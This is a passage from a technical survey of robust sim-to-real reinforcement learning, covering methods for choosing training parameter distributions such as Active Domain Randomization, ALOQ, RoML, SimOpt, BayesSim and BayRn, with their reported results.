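| Varied parameters | Coefficients at degree 4 | Cost relative to EPOpt's 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.16 |
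| 4 | 70 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 4.3 |

With ten parameters, the bandit would need more trajectories than it was meant to save. Peng and colleagues' robot arm, which has 95 random parameters, would require almost 3.8 million coefficients. A lower degree, or a penalty that shrinks unimportant coefficients towards zero, would reduce these numbers but make some weak regions harder to represent. The experiments tested only the two rows with the fewest coefficients.

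### Rewarding settings that change behaviour

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, dropped the regression model. Their method trains a second set of policies to propose settings and rewards them when the robot behaves differently from usual. (OpenAI's Automatic Domain Randomization, which has the same initials, is a separate method that widens the parameter ranges as the policy improves.)

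The method needs a reference environment, usually the simulator with its default parameters. Each round of training has four parts:

1. Ten or fifteen small networks, called particles, each propose a setting.
2. The simulator runs the current policy once in each proposed setting and once in the reference environment for each proposal.
3. A discriminator, a network trained to tell the two kinds of trajectory apart, estimates how likely each proposed setting's trajectory is to come from a randomised environment. The particle's reward is the logarithm of this estimate.
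4. The robot's policy trains on the trajectories from the proposed settings, the particles train on their rewards, and the discriminator trains on both kinds of trajectory.

If the discriminator cannot tell the trajectories apart, it gives an estimate of 0.5 and the particle's reward is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. An estimate of 0.9 raises the reward to about −0.11. The particles therefore move towards settings where the policy's trajectories differ noticeably from those in the reference environment. As the policy learns to handle those settings, the difference should shrink, so the reward falls and the particles move to other settings.

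A particle changes each parameter by at most 5% of that parameter's range at a time and restarts from a random setting after every 50 changes. The training rule, Stein variational policy gradient, adds a term that pushes the particles apart so that they do not all propose the same hard setting.

Unusual behaviour is an indirect measure of difficulty. A follow-up, *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020), describes the reference environment as "generally easier" than the proposed ones, and the method depends on this being true. But a hopper with an unusually light torso may jump further than the reference hopper and achieve a higher return. Its trajectories would look different, so the particles would receive a high reward for proposing a setting that needs no extra training.

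The discriminator's output can also depend on the physics itself. The discriminator takes the state, action and next state at each step of a trajectory, and its estimates are averaged over the steps. With a stronger engine, the same action produces a different next state, however well the policy flies. In principle, the discriminator could still identify such a setting after the policy had mastered it. Mehta and colleagues found that the trajectories became harder to distinguish as the policy improved, so this was not a serious problem on their tasks.

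Mehta and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps, counting only the steps in randomised settings. Because the active method also simulates reference trajectories, it had simulated roughly twice as many trajectories as uniform sampling at the same point on the learning curves. The curves therefore show the benefit for a given amount of policy training. The active method saves simulation only if it reaches the same performance with less than about half the policy training.

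### Lunar Lander, Ergo-Reacher and a real arm

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly in a marked zone, using little fuel. Mehta and colleagues varied only the strength of the main engine. The default is 13, the training range was 8 to 20, and strengths from 8 to 11 were the hardest. They compared four ways to choose the training settings:

- The default strength alone gave a policy that failed with weak engines.
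- Uniform sampling from 8 to 20 also failed with weak engines, even though a quarter of its draws lay between 8 and 11.
- A hand-picked range of 8 to 11 gave a policy that worked across the full range, including strengths it had never trained on.
- Active Domain Randomization came close to the hand-picked range without knowing which engines were hard.

All the methods solved the task at strengths above 12, so training on easy settings was mostly unnecessary.

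The active sampler chose engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until about 800,000 steps. It moved to weak engines only after the policy had learned to handle the strong ones. A training budget of 700,000 steps would have missed the most useful part of the schedule.

Active domain randomization also failed when the range included settings that made landing nearly impossible. In an earlier experiment, the range of engine strengths went down to 6, but below about 8 the lander nearly always hits the ground too fast. The particles kept proposing these strengths, and the policy became useless. Raising the lower limit to 8 fixed the problem. Mehta and colleagues see a practical benefit in this behavior, because the proposals show an engineer which part of the range causes trouble before anyone uses a real robot. The engineer still has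 to notice the problem and retrain the policy. RARL has a similar weakness when its opponent is too strong.

The case for active sampling should be stronger when more parameters vary, since uniform draws then become sparse. Mehta and colleagues tested this on two arm tasks:

- In Pusher, a simulated arm pushes a puck to a target, with the puck's friction and damping varied between 0.67 and 1 times their defaults. The tests used values between 0.5 and 0.67, where the puck slides further. The active method did better than uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions.
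- In Ergo-Reacher, an arm with four joints has to touch a target. Eight parameters vary, two for each joint. The hardest test combined the lowest motor torque from training with joint values just outside the training range. In some positions, the arm then sagged under its own weight and was too weak to lift itself again. The active method scored higher than uniform sampling, and its results varied less between runs.

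On Pusher, policies trained with uniform sampling learned good behaviour early in training and later lost it. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, a common problem in neural networks. Policies trained with the active method showed only slight forgetting. Each simulated result combines five training runs, with five starts per run.

They also transferred the policies to a small 3D-printed arm, the Poppy Ergo Jr. They varied the motor torque on the reaching task and the puck's friction on a pushing task, and tested five policies per method on 25 targets each. The active method did as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less. The 125 trials for each method and condition measure precisely how those ten policies performed, but because each method had only five training runs, they are weaker evidence of what another run would produce.

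Mehta and colleagues found that a trained sampler can also help train new policies. They kept the particles and discriminator from a finished Lunar Lander run and restarted the lander's policy from random weights. The new policy worked across a wider range of engine strengths than the original, but it learned more slowly on the default engine. One search could therefore be reused for several policies, though they tested this on only one task with one varied parameter.

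### Rare settings that decide the mean return

A setting can matter a great deal even when the objective is the mean return. If a collision reduces the return by 5,000 points and happens in 2% of trajectories, it lowers the mean by 100. Yet a batch of 24 random trajectories has a 62% chance of containing no collisions. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, call these cases "significant rare events". Their method, ALOQ, searches for the policy with the best mean return and chooses settings that reveal such events sooner.

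ALOQ fits a Gaussian process to the return $\eta(\pi, p)$ as a function of both the policy's parameters and the setting. It then alternates between two choices:

1. It picks a policy. For each candidate, it averages the predicted returns over the source distribution to estimate the mean return $J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$ and the uncertainty of that estimate. It chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, as in upper-confidence sampling.
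2. It picks the setting whose simulation would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's mean return:

$$p_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{p}\; \operatorname{Var}\left[J_{\text{mean}}(\pi) \;\middle|\; \text{data so far, and a trajectory at } p\right].$$

The algorithm can calculate this variance in advance because, in a Gaussian process, it depends on where the data lie and not on the returns observed there. This method of estimating an average from a few well-chosen points is called Bayesian quadrature. After simulating the chosen pair, ALOQ runs a second trajectory with the policy that currently looks best, to check that the estimate for that policy was not just luck.

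A standard Gaussian process assumes the function varies at a similar rate everywhere, but returns drop abruptly where a robot starts hitting a wall. ALOQ therefore stretches and compresses the input scales to make the function smoother before fitting it.

The first tests used a simulated three-joint arm that had to bring its tip close to a target. In the collision task, the arm's distance from a nearby wall was uncertain, and the obvious arm position had a 12% chance of hitting it. In the breakage task, some angles of the first joint had a 5% chance of breaking it. The table gives the median and quartiles of the final policy's expected cost over 20 runs, where lower is better.

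| Method | Collision task | Breakage task |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 (7.6 to 22.3) | 7.7 (4.6 to 16.7) |
| ALOQ with random settings | 16.4 (12.8 to 25.1) | 15.4 (6.6 to 102.7) |
| Bayesian optimisation of the policy only | 40.0 (26.7 to 42.1) | 100.6 (13.2 to 106.7) |
| TRPO | 28.3 (27.8 to 28.6) | 148.0 (146.0 to 150.0) |

Comparing the top two rows isolates the effect of choosing the settings. This choice roughly halved the median cost and, on the breakage task, prevented most of the very bad runs. TRPO stayed at a poor policy even when Paul and colleagues extended its training to 10,000 trajectories. It solved both tasks when they removed the wall and the risk of breakage.

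In another test, they first estimated the joints' friction from trial data and then searched for a policy. ALOQ's average cost was 19.8, compared with 28.8 for a policy optimised for the single most likely friction. ALOQ had a cost below 20 slightly less often (61% of cases against 67%), but it had a cost of 70 or more in only 0.2% of cases, against 4.2%. Optimising the mean cost was enough to produce a cautious policy here, because the rare failures had high enough costs to affect the mean.

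Their larger test used a six-legged robot. Each of its two front and two back legs had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing. This gives 81 possible bodies, and the robot has only about a 52% chance of being undamaged. ALOQ found a walking policy with a much higher expected reward than the version with random settings. For a physical test, Paul and colleagues limited the damage to the back legs, and the resulting policy worked well on the real robot.

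ALOQ does this only with small policies. The walking controller had 36 parameters, and the search was possible because an archive of good gaits had already reduced them to six dimensions. Its computing time also grows with the cube of the number of trajectories, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long to process.

### Choosing a distribution for each update

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to neural networks. A policy gradient algorithm now improves the policy, and Bayesian optimisation chooses only the distribution of settings for each batch. If $\psi$ describes that distribution, the aim is to choose

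$$\psi_n = \arg\max_{\psi}\; J_{\text{mean}}\left(\text{Update}(\pi_n, \psi)\right),$$

where $\text{Update}(\pi_n, \psi)$ is the policy that results from training $\pi_n$ on one batch drawn from the distribution $\psi$. A setting is therefore valuable if training on it improves the next policy's mean return, whether or not the current policy does badly there.

A Gaussian process learns to predict this improvement from past iterations. It cannot take the policy's weights as input, because Bayesian optimisation rarely works in more than about 20 dimensions and the Half-Cheetah policy had over 20,000 weights. Paul and colleagues replaced the weights with a "fingerprint" of the policy, consisting of the iteration number and a normal distribution fitted to either the states the policy visits or the actions it takes. Many policies share a fingerprint, but it only needs enough detail to help choose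 $\psi$. State and action fingerprints worked about equally well, so an engineer can use whichever is smaller.

Training on $\psi$ instead of the source distribution gives a biased gradient. The method does not correct this bias, because it scores each choice by the updated policy's mean return under the true probabilities. A biased batch with more collisions can be more useful than an unbiased batch with none.

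They tested the method on three tasks with rare but decisive conditions:

- In Cliff Walker, the policy scores more the closer it walks to a cliff edge whose position varies, and a fall costs 5,000.
- Half-Cheetah should run at a speed of 2 in 98% of trajectories. In the other 2%, the target is 4 and carries a large bonus.
- Ant can run at any speed, but speeds above 2 carry a 5% chance of damage, with a large penalty.

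The table gives the median expected return over ten runs. "Every setting" means that training simulates all possible settings in each iteration and weights them by their true probabilities. "Random distribution" means that $\psi$ changes at random from one iteration to the next.

| Training | Cliff Walker | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint Policy Optimisation | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
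| Source distribution | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| EPOpt | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| Every setting | not tested | 2,796 | 273 |
| Random distribution | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| ALOQ | 57 | not tested | not tested |

Training on the source distribution did not account for the rare events at all. The cheetah stayed near a speed of 2, and the ant exceeded the safe speed about half the time. Simulating every setting included the rare events in every iteration but gave them too little weight, so it helped less than active selection.

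The comparison with EPOpt is less direct, because EPOpt optimises CVaR and the table reports the mean. On Half-Cheetah, where the rare event is a bonus, Paul and colleagues trained EPOpt on the best fifth of trajectories rather than the worst. It eventually did fairly well but needed about five times as many samples.

The method simulated rare events far more often than they actually occur, raising the chance of the faster target from 2% to around 60% on Half-Cheetah and the chance of damage from 5% to about 50% on Ant. When Paul and colleagues instead fixed the chance of damage at a single value between 30% and 70% throughout training, the ant learned more slowly at first but eventually reached the same performance. An engineer who already knows which event matters may therefore get most of the benefit by simply simulating it more often.

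In both MuJoCo tasks, $\psi$ was a single probability, which is easy to search over. The method also has to measure the mean return after each update, by running the new policy in every possible setting or, for continuous parameters, at the points of a numerical integration rule. Ten parameters with five values each would give almost ten million settings to test after every update, though Paul and colleagues argue that few parameters usually vary in practice.

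## Treating each parameter setting as a task (2014–2023)

Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks, such as a collection of Atari games. Researchers in that field also have to decide which task to train on next. Narayanaswami and colleagues describe robust training in the same terms. Each parameter setting is a task, the source distribution is a distribution over tasks, and a robust policy is a multi-task policy that does not receive its task as an input.

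A finite list of tasks often has no useful order, and a good score at Pong is little evidence of a good score at Breakout. Parameter settings have coordinates, which makes a large difference to how many trajectories are needed to search them. Ten values for each of Hopper's four parameters give 10,000 settings. A bandit that treated them as unrelated arms would need 10,000 trajectories, or more than 40 of EPOpt's batches, to try each one once. EffAcTS avoided this by fitting a smooth curve to the returns from a few trajectories. Training can also carry over between nearby settings, since an update that steadies the hopper at mass 8 will probably help at 8.2 too.

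Neighbouring tasks can require different solutions. *Active Contextual Policy Search* (Fabisch and Metzen, 2014) gives the example of a robot arm reaching for a point. If the point moves slightly, an obstacle may block the direct path, and the old solution no longer works.

### Progress, shortfall and novelty

Fabisch and Metzen studied a simulated arm that learns to throw a ball at targets on the ground. The tasks are target positions, and the policy does receive the position as an input. A bandit chooses the target for each throw from a fixed list, and its payoff is the improvement on the best earlier return for that target:

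$$\max\left(0,\; R(\tau) - R_{\text{best}}(p)\right).$$

If the best return so far is 800, a new return of 950 gives the bandit a reward of 150, and a return of 700 gives it a reward of zero. Targets that the policy has mastered or cannot learn soon stop giving rewards. Because rewards change as the policy improves, the bandit gives less weight to old ones. With a discount of 0.99 per trial, a reward from 100 trials ago counts about 37% as much as a new one.

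They also tried the negative return as the payoff, which makes the bandit favour the tasks with the lowest returns, much as training on a worst subset does. In an artificial test with 25 tasks, this did significantly worse than random choice. The best attainable return differed between tasks, and the bandit kept choosing tasks where that maximum was low. Using progress as the payoff did considerably better than random choice. A hand-made rule that practised only the four tasks where errors reduced the return most also learned very quickly at first. Practising hard tasks was therefore useful, but a low return did not identify them well.

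In the throwing task, a perfect throw scores zero at every target, so differences in the highest possible return cannot explain the results. Favoring targets with low returns still did worse than random choice or a fixed rotation. The progress rule started slightly behind random choice but eventually did better. These tests measured average performance, so they do not show whether worst-subset training would have achieved its aim of raising the lowest returns.

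Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, dealt with unequal limits by comparing each Atari score with a target score from published results:

$$m_i = \frac{\text{target}_i - \text{score}_i}{\text{target}_i}.$$

Their simplest sampler picks game $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{m_i/\kappa}$, where a smaller $\kappa$ concentrates training on the games furthest below their targets. With $\kappa = 0.2$, three games at 90%, 50% and 20% of their targets would receive about 2%, 18% and 80% of the episodes. A second sampler is a bandit with $m_i$ as its reward. A third uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of games, with a reward that also depends on the agent's three worst games.

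The table shows the average fraction of the target score for four of the seven sets of games. Each game's fraction is capped at 1 so that an excellent score in one game cannot offset failure in another.

| Sampler | 6 games | 8 games | 12 games | 21 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.316 | 0.295 | 0.260 | 0.308 |
| Proportional to $e^{m_i/\kappa}$ | 0.799 | 0.915 | 0.650 | 0.607 |
| Bandit | 0.779 | 0.938 | 0.673 | 0.375 |
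| Learned order | 0.779 | 0.963 | 0.587 | 0.648 |

The simplest sampler clearly beat uniform sampling on all seven sets. Its smallest gain was from 0.398 to 0.601, on another set of six games. Unlike a worst subset, it ranks tasks by how far the policy falls short of a reasonable target score. This is close to ranking by regret, the gap between the best attainable return and the policy's return. Target scores are hard to find for robust training. Nobody publishes the best attainable return for a hopper of mass 8.3, and estimating it would mean training a separate policy at that mass.

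Kaddour, Sæmundsson and Deisenroth (2020), in *Probabilistic Active Meta-Learning*, choose tasks without using returns at all. Their aim is to learn a model that predicts a robot's motion, which a planner could use later. The method represents each task it has seen as a probability distribution $q_i$ in a learned space, where tasks with similar dynamics lie close together. It then picks the candidate task $h$ with the highest surprisal,

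$$u(h) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(h)\right),$$

which is the one least like the $N$ tasks already seen. Scoring a candidate requires no new trajectory.

They tested this on a cart with one swinging pole, a cart with two, and a two-link arm, varying lengths and masses. They began with three or four tasks and added 15 more, one at a time. On 100 test tasks, the model's predictions were more accurate than with uniform sampling or with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads its choices evenly over each parameter's range. In another test, the pole's mass varied but the sampler could choose only its length. After one added task, the error was about as low as the other methods' error after five. The sampler often chose short poles, where differences in mass have a more visible effect.

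This method selects settings with unfamiliar dynamics, whereas a worst-subset method would repeatedly select settings where a policy fails. That makes sense when trajectories are hard to collect and little is known about the settings. But unfamiliar dynamics may be easy to control, and the experiments did not train a policy, so they don't show whether training on the selected settings would make one more robust.

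### Reweighting instead of selecting

Worst-subset training either keeps a trajectory or discards it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use all the data but change its weight. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), is for supervised learning with known groups of examples. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$, the aim is

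$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. After measuring a loss in one group, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\beta L_g}$, where $\beta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights. It then takes a gradient step in proportion to $q_g$. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 2 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, ten rounds that measure both groups change the weights to 0.73 and 0.27. An earlier algorithm had picked the worst group at every iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found it unstable.

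They tested group DRO on three datasets where a misleading cue works for most examples. In the bird images, for instance, most waterbirds appear in front of water. The table gives each method's accuracy in the worst group after tuning.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed extra weight on rare groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
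| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points lower with group DRO than with ordinary training.

Fixed weights cannot always produce the best worst case. In the earlier example of a robot on a slippery or rough table, suppose the medium push scores 4 on both tables instead of 6, and the robot must always use the same push. The medium push has the best worst case because the soft and hard pushes each score zero on one table. But under any weights, either the soft or the hard push averages at least 5, so maximizing the weighted average never selects the medium push. Changing the weights during training does not guarantee a solution either, because the convergence proof for group DRO requires a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex.

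Group DRO also needed strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the network's weights or stopping training early. Without it, the network fitted every training example, so group DRO had no high-loss groups to emphasise, and its worst-group accuracy on the faces was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. A simulator can supply new trajectories indefinitely, but a similar problem could arise if a policy trains on a short list of settings and learns to perform well in all of them.

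This method is harder to apply to continuous parameters because someone has to divide them into groups. In the convex case, the bound on the error after $T$ steps grows at least in proportion to the number of groups and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Doubling the number of groups can therefore require about four times as many steps for the same bound.

### Over-sampling hard tasks with RoML

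Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy to adapt to a new task from its first experiences there, often by using memory. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) make such policies robust by maximising CVaR over tasks.

CVaR over tasks, like the CVaR over settings that EffAcTS targets, can be optimized with baselines other than the cut-off return. Greenberg and colleagues proved that its gradient is unbiased with any baseline that does not depend on the policy's weights. They conclude that standard algorithms such as PPO, which use a learned value estimate as the baseline, are safe to use.

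Their first method, CVaR-ML, works like EPOpt but ranks tasks instead of trajectories. The proof assumes that tasks are ranked by expected return, but the experiments ranked each task on a single sequence of runs, so CVaR-ML could still select tasks whose returns were low by chance, as EPOpt does with trajectories.

Their main method, RoML, changes the distribution from which it draws tasks. It uses the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding rare events, and each iteration has four steps:

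1. Draw a batch of tasks from the current sampling distribution.
2. Run the policy on them and train on all the results.
3. Find the fifth of the batch with the lowest returns, or a larger group if more tasks fall below the estimated cut-off for the source distribution.
4. Fit the next sampling distribution to these tasks. Each task has a weight equal to its probability under the source distribution divided by its probability under the current one.

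The weights in step 4 stop the sampler from drifting towards ever rarer tasks. In one of their problems, the rain intensity follows an exponential distribution. Suppose its mean is 1, and the current sampling distribution has a mean of 3. If the lowest returns come from intensities of 3 and 6, their weights are about 0.41 and 0.05. The next sampling distribution then has a mean of about 3.4, compared with 4.5 without weights.

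If a sampler knew exactly which tasks were in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, drawing only those would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most $\varepsilon$ times its original value. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is equivalent to using up to 20 times as much data. RoML only approximates such a sampler, because its sampling distribution must belong to a family that the engineer chooses.

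In the rain problem, the policy must reach a goal by a short, slippery bridge or a longer, safer route. Policies trained the ordinary way learned to use the bridge and occasionally fell, while those trained with either robust method learned to take the longer route. The next table gives CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in harder MuJoCo tasks, averaged over 30 training runs. The baseline is VariBAD, a meta-learning algorithm that forms a belief about the task from experience.

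| Task and varied parameters | VariBAD | CVaR-ML | RoML with VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 |
| Half-Cheetah, mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 |
| Half-Cheetah, ten parameters (set b) | 1,536 | 141 | 1,697 |
| Half-Cheetah, ten parameters (set c) | 988 | 81 | 999 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 | not tested | 1,378 |
| Ant, mass | 1,370 | not tested | 1,385 |

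CVaR-ML did not learn in any Half-Cheetah task, even with long training, so an unbiased gradient was evidently not enough. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that discarding most of each batch left too little data for an update. RoML improved on its baseline's CVaR in all 18 comparisons, though some gains were very small. It also slightly raised the mean in 5 of the 18 comparisons.

RoML can miss a region of weak performance if the family of distributions it samples from is too simple. If a hopper fails at both low and high masses, a distribution with a single peak cannot concentrate on both. The method also works poorly on discrete lists of unrelated tasks, which give the distribution no structure to fit.

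### When settings help or hinder each other

Updating a policy on one setting, $p_1$, can raise or lower its return in another, $p_2$. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the expected returns in the two settings, a small step $\beta g_1$ changes the expected return in $p_2$ by about $\beta\, g_1^\top g_2$. Training on one setting therefore also improves the policy in the other when the product is positive, but makes it worse there when the product is negative, as happens with the slippery and rough tables if the policy cannot tell them apart.

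*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* describes a case where only some of the parameters can be identified in time. A robot arm has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes all sizes. After a few movements, the robot can infer how strongly its motors respond, but it cannot learn the peg's size before choosing a box. It should therefore adapt to its motors but choose the farther box, since the peg may be too large for the nearer one.

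The proposed method, SIRSA, gives the policy a set of possible parameter values as input, specified by a centre and a width for each parameter. As the robot moves, several networks predict the parameters from its recent motion. The average of their predictions becomes the new centre, and their disagreement becomes the new width. During training, SIRSA draws parameters from this set, estimates the return for each draw, and updates the policy to improve the lowest estimates. As the set narrows for a parameter, the policy can become less cautious about it.

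The tests used 20 new sets of parameters per task and 50 settings from each set. The table gives the lowest and mean returns across the 50 settings, averaged over the sets and ten training runs. Set-EPOpt is a version of EPOpt whose policy receives the initial set. The system identification method updates the set but trains for the mean return.

| Method | Half-Cheetah: lowest | Half-Cheetah: mean | Peg insertion: lowest | Peg insertion: mean |
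|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | 2,272 | 2,717 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| Set-EPOpt | 3,806 | 4,477 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| System identification | 3,774 | 4,393 | 73.7 | 101.3 |
| SIRSA | 4,146 | 4,872 | 83.4 | 109.5 |
| Policy given the true parameters | 4,246 | 4,851 | 78.2 | 122.0 |

SIRSA had better worst-case and mean performance than the other methods that also lacked the true parameters. But on Minitaur, a four-legged robot, most methods performed about equally well. Even the policy given the true parameters had no advantage there, so knowing them probably mattered little.

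Much of the improvement over EPOpt came from the extra input, which gave Set-EPOpt's policy a narrower range of parameters for each test, while EPOpt's policy had to cover the full range. But when the test set was the full Half-Cheetah range, so that the input gave no such advantage, Set-EPOpt still scored 3,360, compared with 1,516 for EPOpt and 4,281 for SIRSA. Set-EPOpt still beat EPOpt there, so training on many smaller sets may be easier than training on one large set from the beginning.

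SIRSA needs the true parameters during training, which a simulator can provide, and an initial range for them at deployment. When the true parameters lay outside that range, SIRSA and system identification lost performance more slowly than Set-EPOpt because they could move the range as the robot gathered experience.

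## Fitting the parameter distribution to a few real trials (2016–2026)

The samplers described so far choose training settings without data from the target. With a few real trials, an engineer can find which settings resemble the target, move the source distribution towards them, and retrain the policy. Rapid motor adaptation also uses experience from the target, but it adjusts the robot's behaviour while the robot runs rather than changing what the policy trains on.

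### The Bayesian update in EPOpt

Rajeswaran and colleagues combined worst-tenth training with an update of this kind. Each round trains a policy on the current source distribution $P$, runs it once in the target, and uses the recorded trajectory $\tau$ to revise $P$:

1. Draw settings $p_1, \dots, p_M$ from a sampling distribution $Q$, which can differ from $P$.
2. Give each setting a weight

$$w_i \;\propto\; \prod_{t} T_{p_i}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \times \frac{P(p_i)}{Q(p_i)}.$$

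3. Fit a normal distribution to the weighted settings and use it as the new $P$.

The product is the likelihood, the probability that a simulator with setting $p_i$ would produce the recorded states. The ratio $P/Q$ is the importance weight, which corrects for drawing from $Q$ instead of $P$. Suppose $P$ is a normal distribution over torso mass with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, but the target's mass is close to 9. Draws from $P$ would rarely land there, so the algorithm uses a uniform $Q$. A setting at mass 9 then has a ratio of $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ relative to one at mass 6. If its likelihood is 100 times higher, it gets about 14 times the weight.

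With this update, the hopper policy described earlier stayed upright after 5 target trajectories and performed well after 11. The target's mass and friction were unknown. With uniform draws and one target trajectory per round, the source distribution matched the target accurately after 10 rounds. Identification was easy because the target was itself simulated and the simulator could reproduce it exactly. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that the draws have to cover the parameter space, which takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows.

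### Matching trajectories with SimOpt and BayesSim

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, applied the idea to physical robots. Their method, SimOpt, measures the distance between real and simulated trajectories as a weighted sum of absolute and squared differences in joint angles and object positions. In each iteration, SimOpt trains a policy, runs it three times on the real robot and simulates it under thousands of parameter settings. SimOpt then moves the source distribution towards the settings with the smallest distances.

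SimOpt limits the KL divergence between the old and new parameter distributions to keep each update small, because all the simulated trajectories come from a policy trained on the old distribution, and that policy may behave badly in settings far from it. SimOpt doesn't need to measure the reward on the real robot or observe the full state of the real system, such as the bend in a rope.

In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It missed at first, but after two iterations, or six real trials, it succeeded in 18 of 20 test trials. In the other, an arm had to open a drawer, and after three real trials it succeeded in all 20 tests. The method saved real trials by using a lot of simulation. One iteration on the drawer task took 20 updates with 9,600 simulated trajectories each, or 192,000 in total.

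A separate test in simulation showed why Chebotar and colleagues started SimOpt with a narrow distribution. When they varied the cabinet's sideways position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer. With wider variation, up to 10 cm, it reached the handle but did not open the drawer. Starting from a narrow distribution, SimOpt learned to open drawers 15 cm away after three iterations and 22 cm away after five. However, they did not compare SimOpt with wide randomisation on the physical arms.

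*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) estimates a posterior (the distribution over parameters after seeing the data) that can have several peaks, whereas SimOpt's normal distribution has only one. BayesSim runs the simulator with many random parameter settings and summarises each trajectory by the mean and variance of its state changes and by how these changes relate to the actions. A network learns to predict a mixture of normal distributions over the parameters from this summary. Given a summary of target trajectories, the network outputs the posterior.

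Ramos and colleagues used 10 simulated target trajectories per problem. In one experiment, they trained policies for a simulated arm that pushes or slides a puck with unknown friction. Sampling friction uniformly from 0.1 to 1.0 worked very well for pushing, where the arm can correct its mistakes, but poorly for sliding, where it usually gets only one attempt. For sliding, sampling from the posterior gave higher returns near the true friction, so a better estimate helped most where the robot could not correct itself.

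### Using only the real return

The method of Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, does not compare trajectories at all. If $\phi$ holds the means and variances of the source distribution, and $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that training on it produces, their method, BayRn, searches for

$$\phi^\star = \arg\max_\phi \; J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\phi),$$

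where $J_{\text{real}}$ is the expected return on the real robot. A Gaussian process predicts this return from $\phi$, and Bayesian optimisation picks the next distribution to try.

Testing each distribution means training a policy in simulation and running it in five real trials. The search tests 5 initial distributions and up to 15 more, so it can use up to 100 real trials. That is far more than SimOpt used, but each trial has to provide only one number. In one of the two tasks, an arm tried to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and no observations were recorded. The operator entered 1 if the ball landed in the cup, 0.5 if it hit the rim and 0 otherwise. SimOpt could not run on this task because there were no trajectories for it to match.

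The other task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Muratore and colleagues trained 20 policies with each method and tested each policy five times on the real device. The median policy from each of BayRn, SimOpt and uniform sampling solved the task, but results varied much more with uniform sampling. On the ball task, BayRn also transferred better than uniform sampling.

Policies trained only at the nominal parameters, taken from data sheets and design files, failed completely on the real pendulum. BayRn's final parameter means differed from the nominal values by less than 10%, and Muratore and colleagues believe that such small differences caused the failure. But the median policy trained on uniformly sampled parameters succeeded without any real data, so the lack of parameter variation in training may have mattered more than the errors in the nominal values.

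On the pendulum, SimOpt sometimes moved to extreme parameters, which produced a useless policy, and that policy's poor trajectories made the next parameter estimate worse. With BayRn, a low real return can mean either that training in simulation failed or that the policy did not transfer, and the Gaussian process cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Different parameters, same motion

The parameters that best match a trajectory need not be the true ones, because the data may not contain enough information to separate the parameters. This is called the identifiability problem. In BayesSim's cart-pole test, a light, long pole and a heavy, short one could both explain the data. In SimOpt's peg task, more damping could offset an error in the compliance of the robot's joints.

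Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, show how errors pass from one parameter to another in a simple model,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta u_t - \phi v_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is position, $u_t$ the input, $v_t$ the velocity and $w_t$ random noise. The parameter $\theta$ is the response to the input, and $\phi$ here is the damping. If the estimate $\hat\phi$ is wrong, the best-fitting $\hat\theta$ has an average error of

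$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta = (\hat\phi - \phi)\,\frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}.$$

Suppose the velocity is always half the input in the recorded motion, and $\hat\phi$ is too high by 0.2. Then $\hat\theta$ is too high by 0.1, and the two errors cancel, since $0.1u - 0.2 \times 0.5u = 0$. The wrong parameters therefore reproduce the recorded motion. But when the robot brakes, so that the velocity is minus half the input, the prediction is off by $0.2u$ at every step. A policy trained with these parameters could brake badly even if it cruises well.

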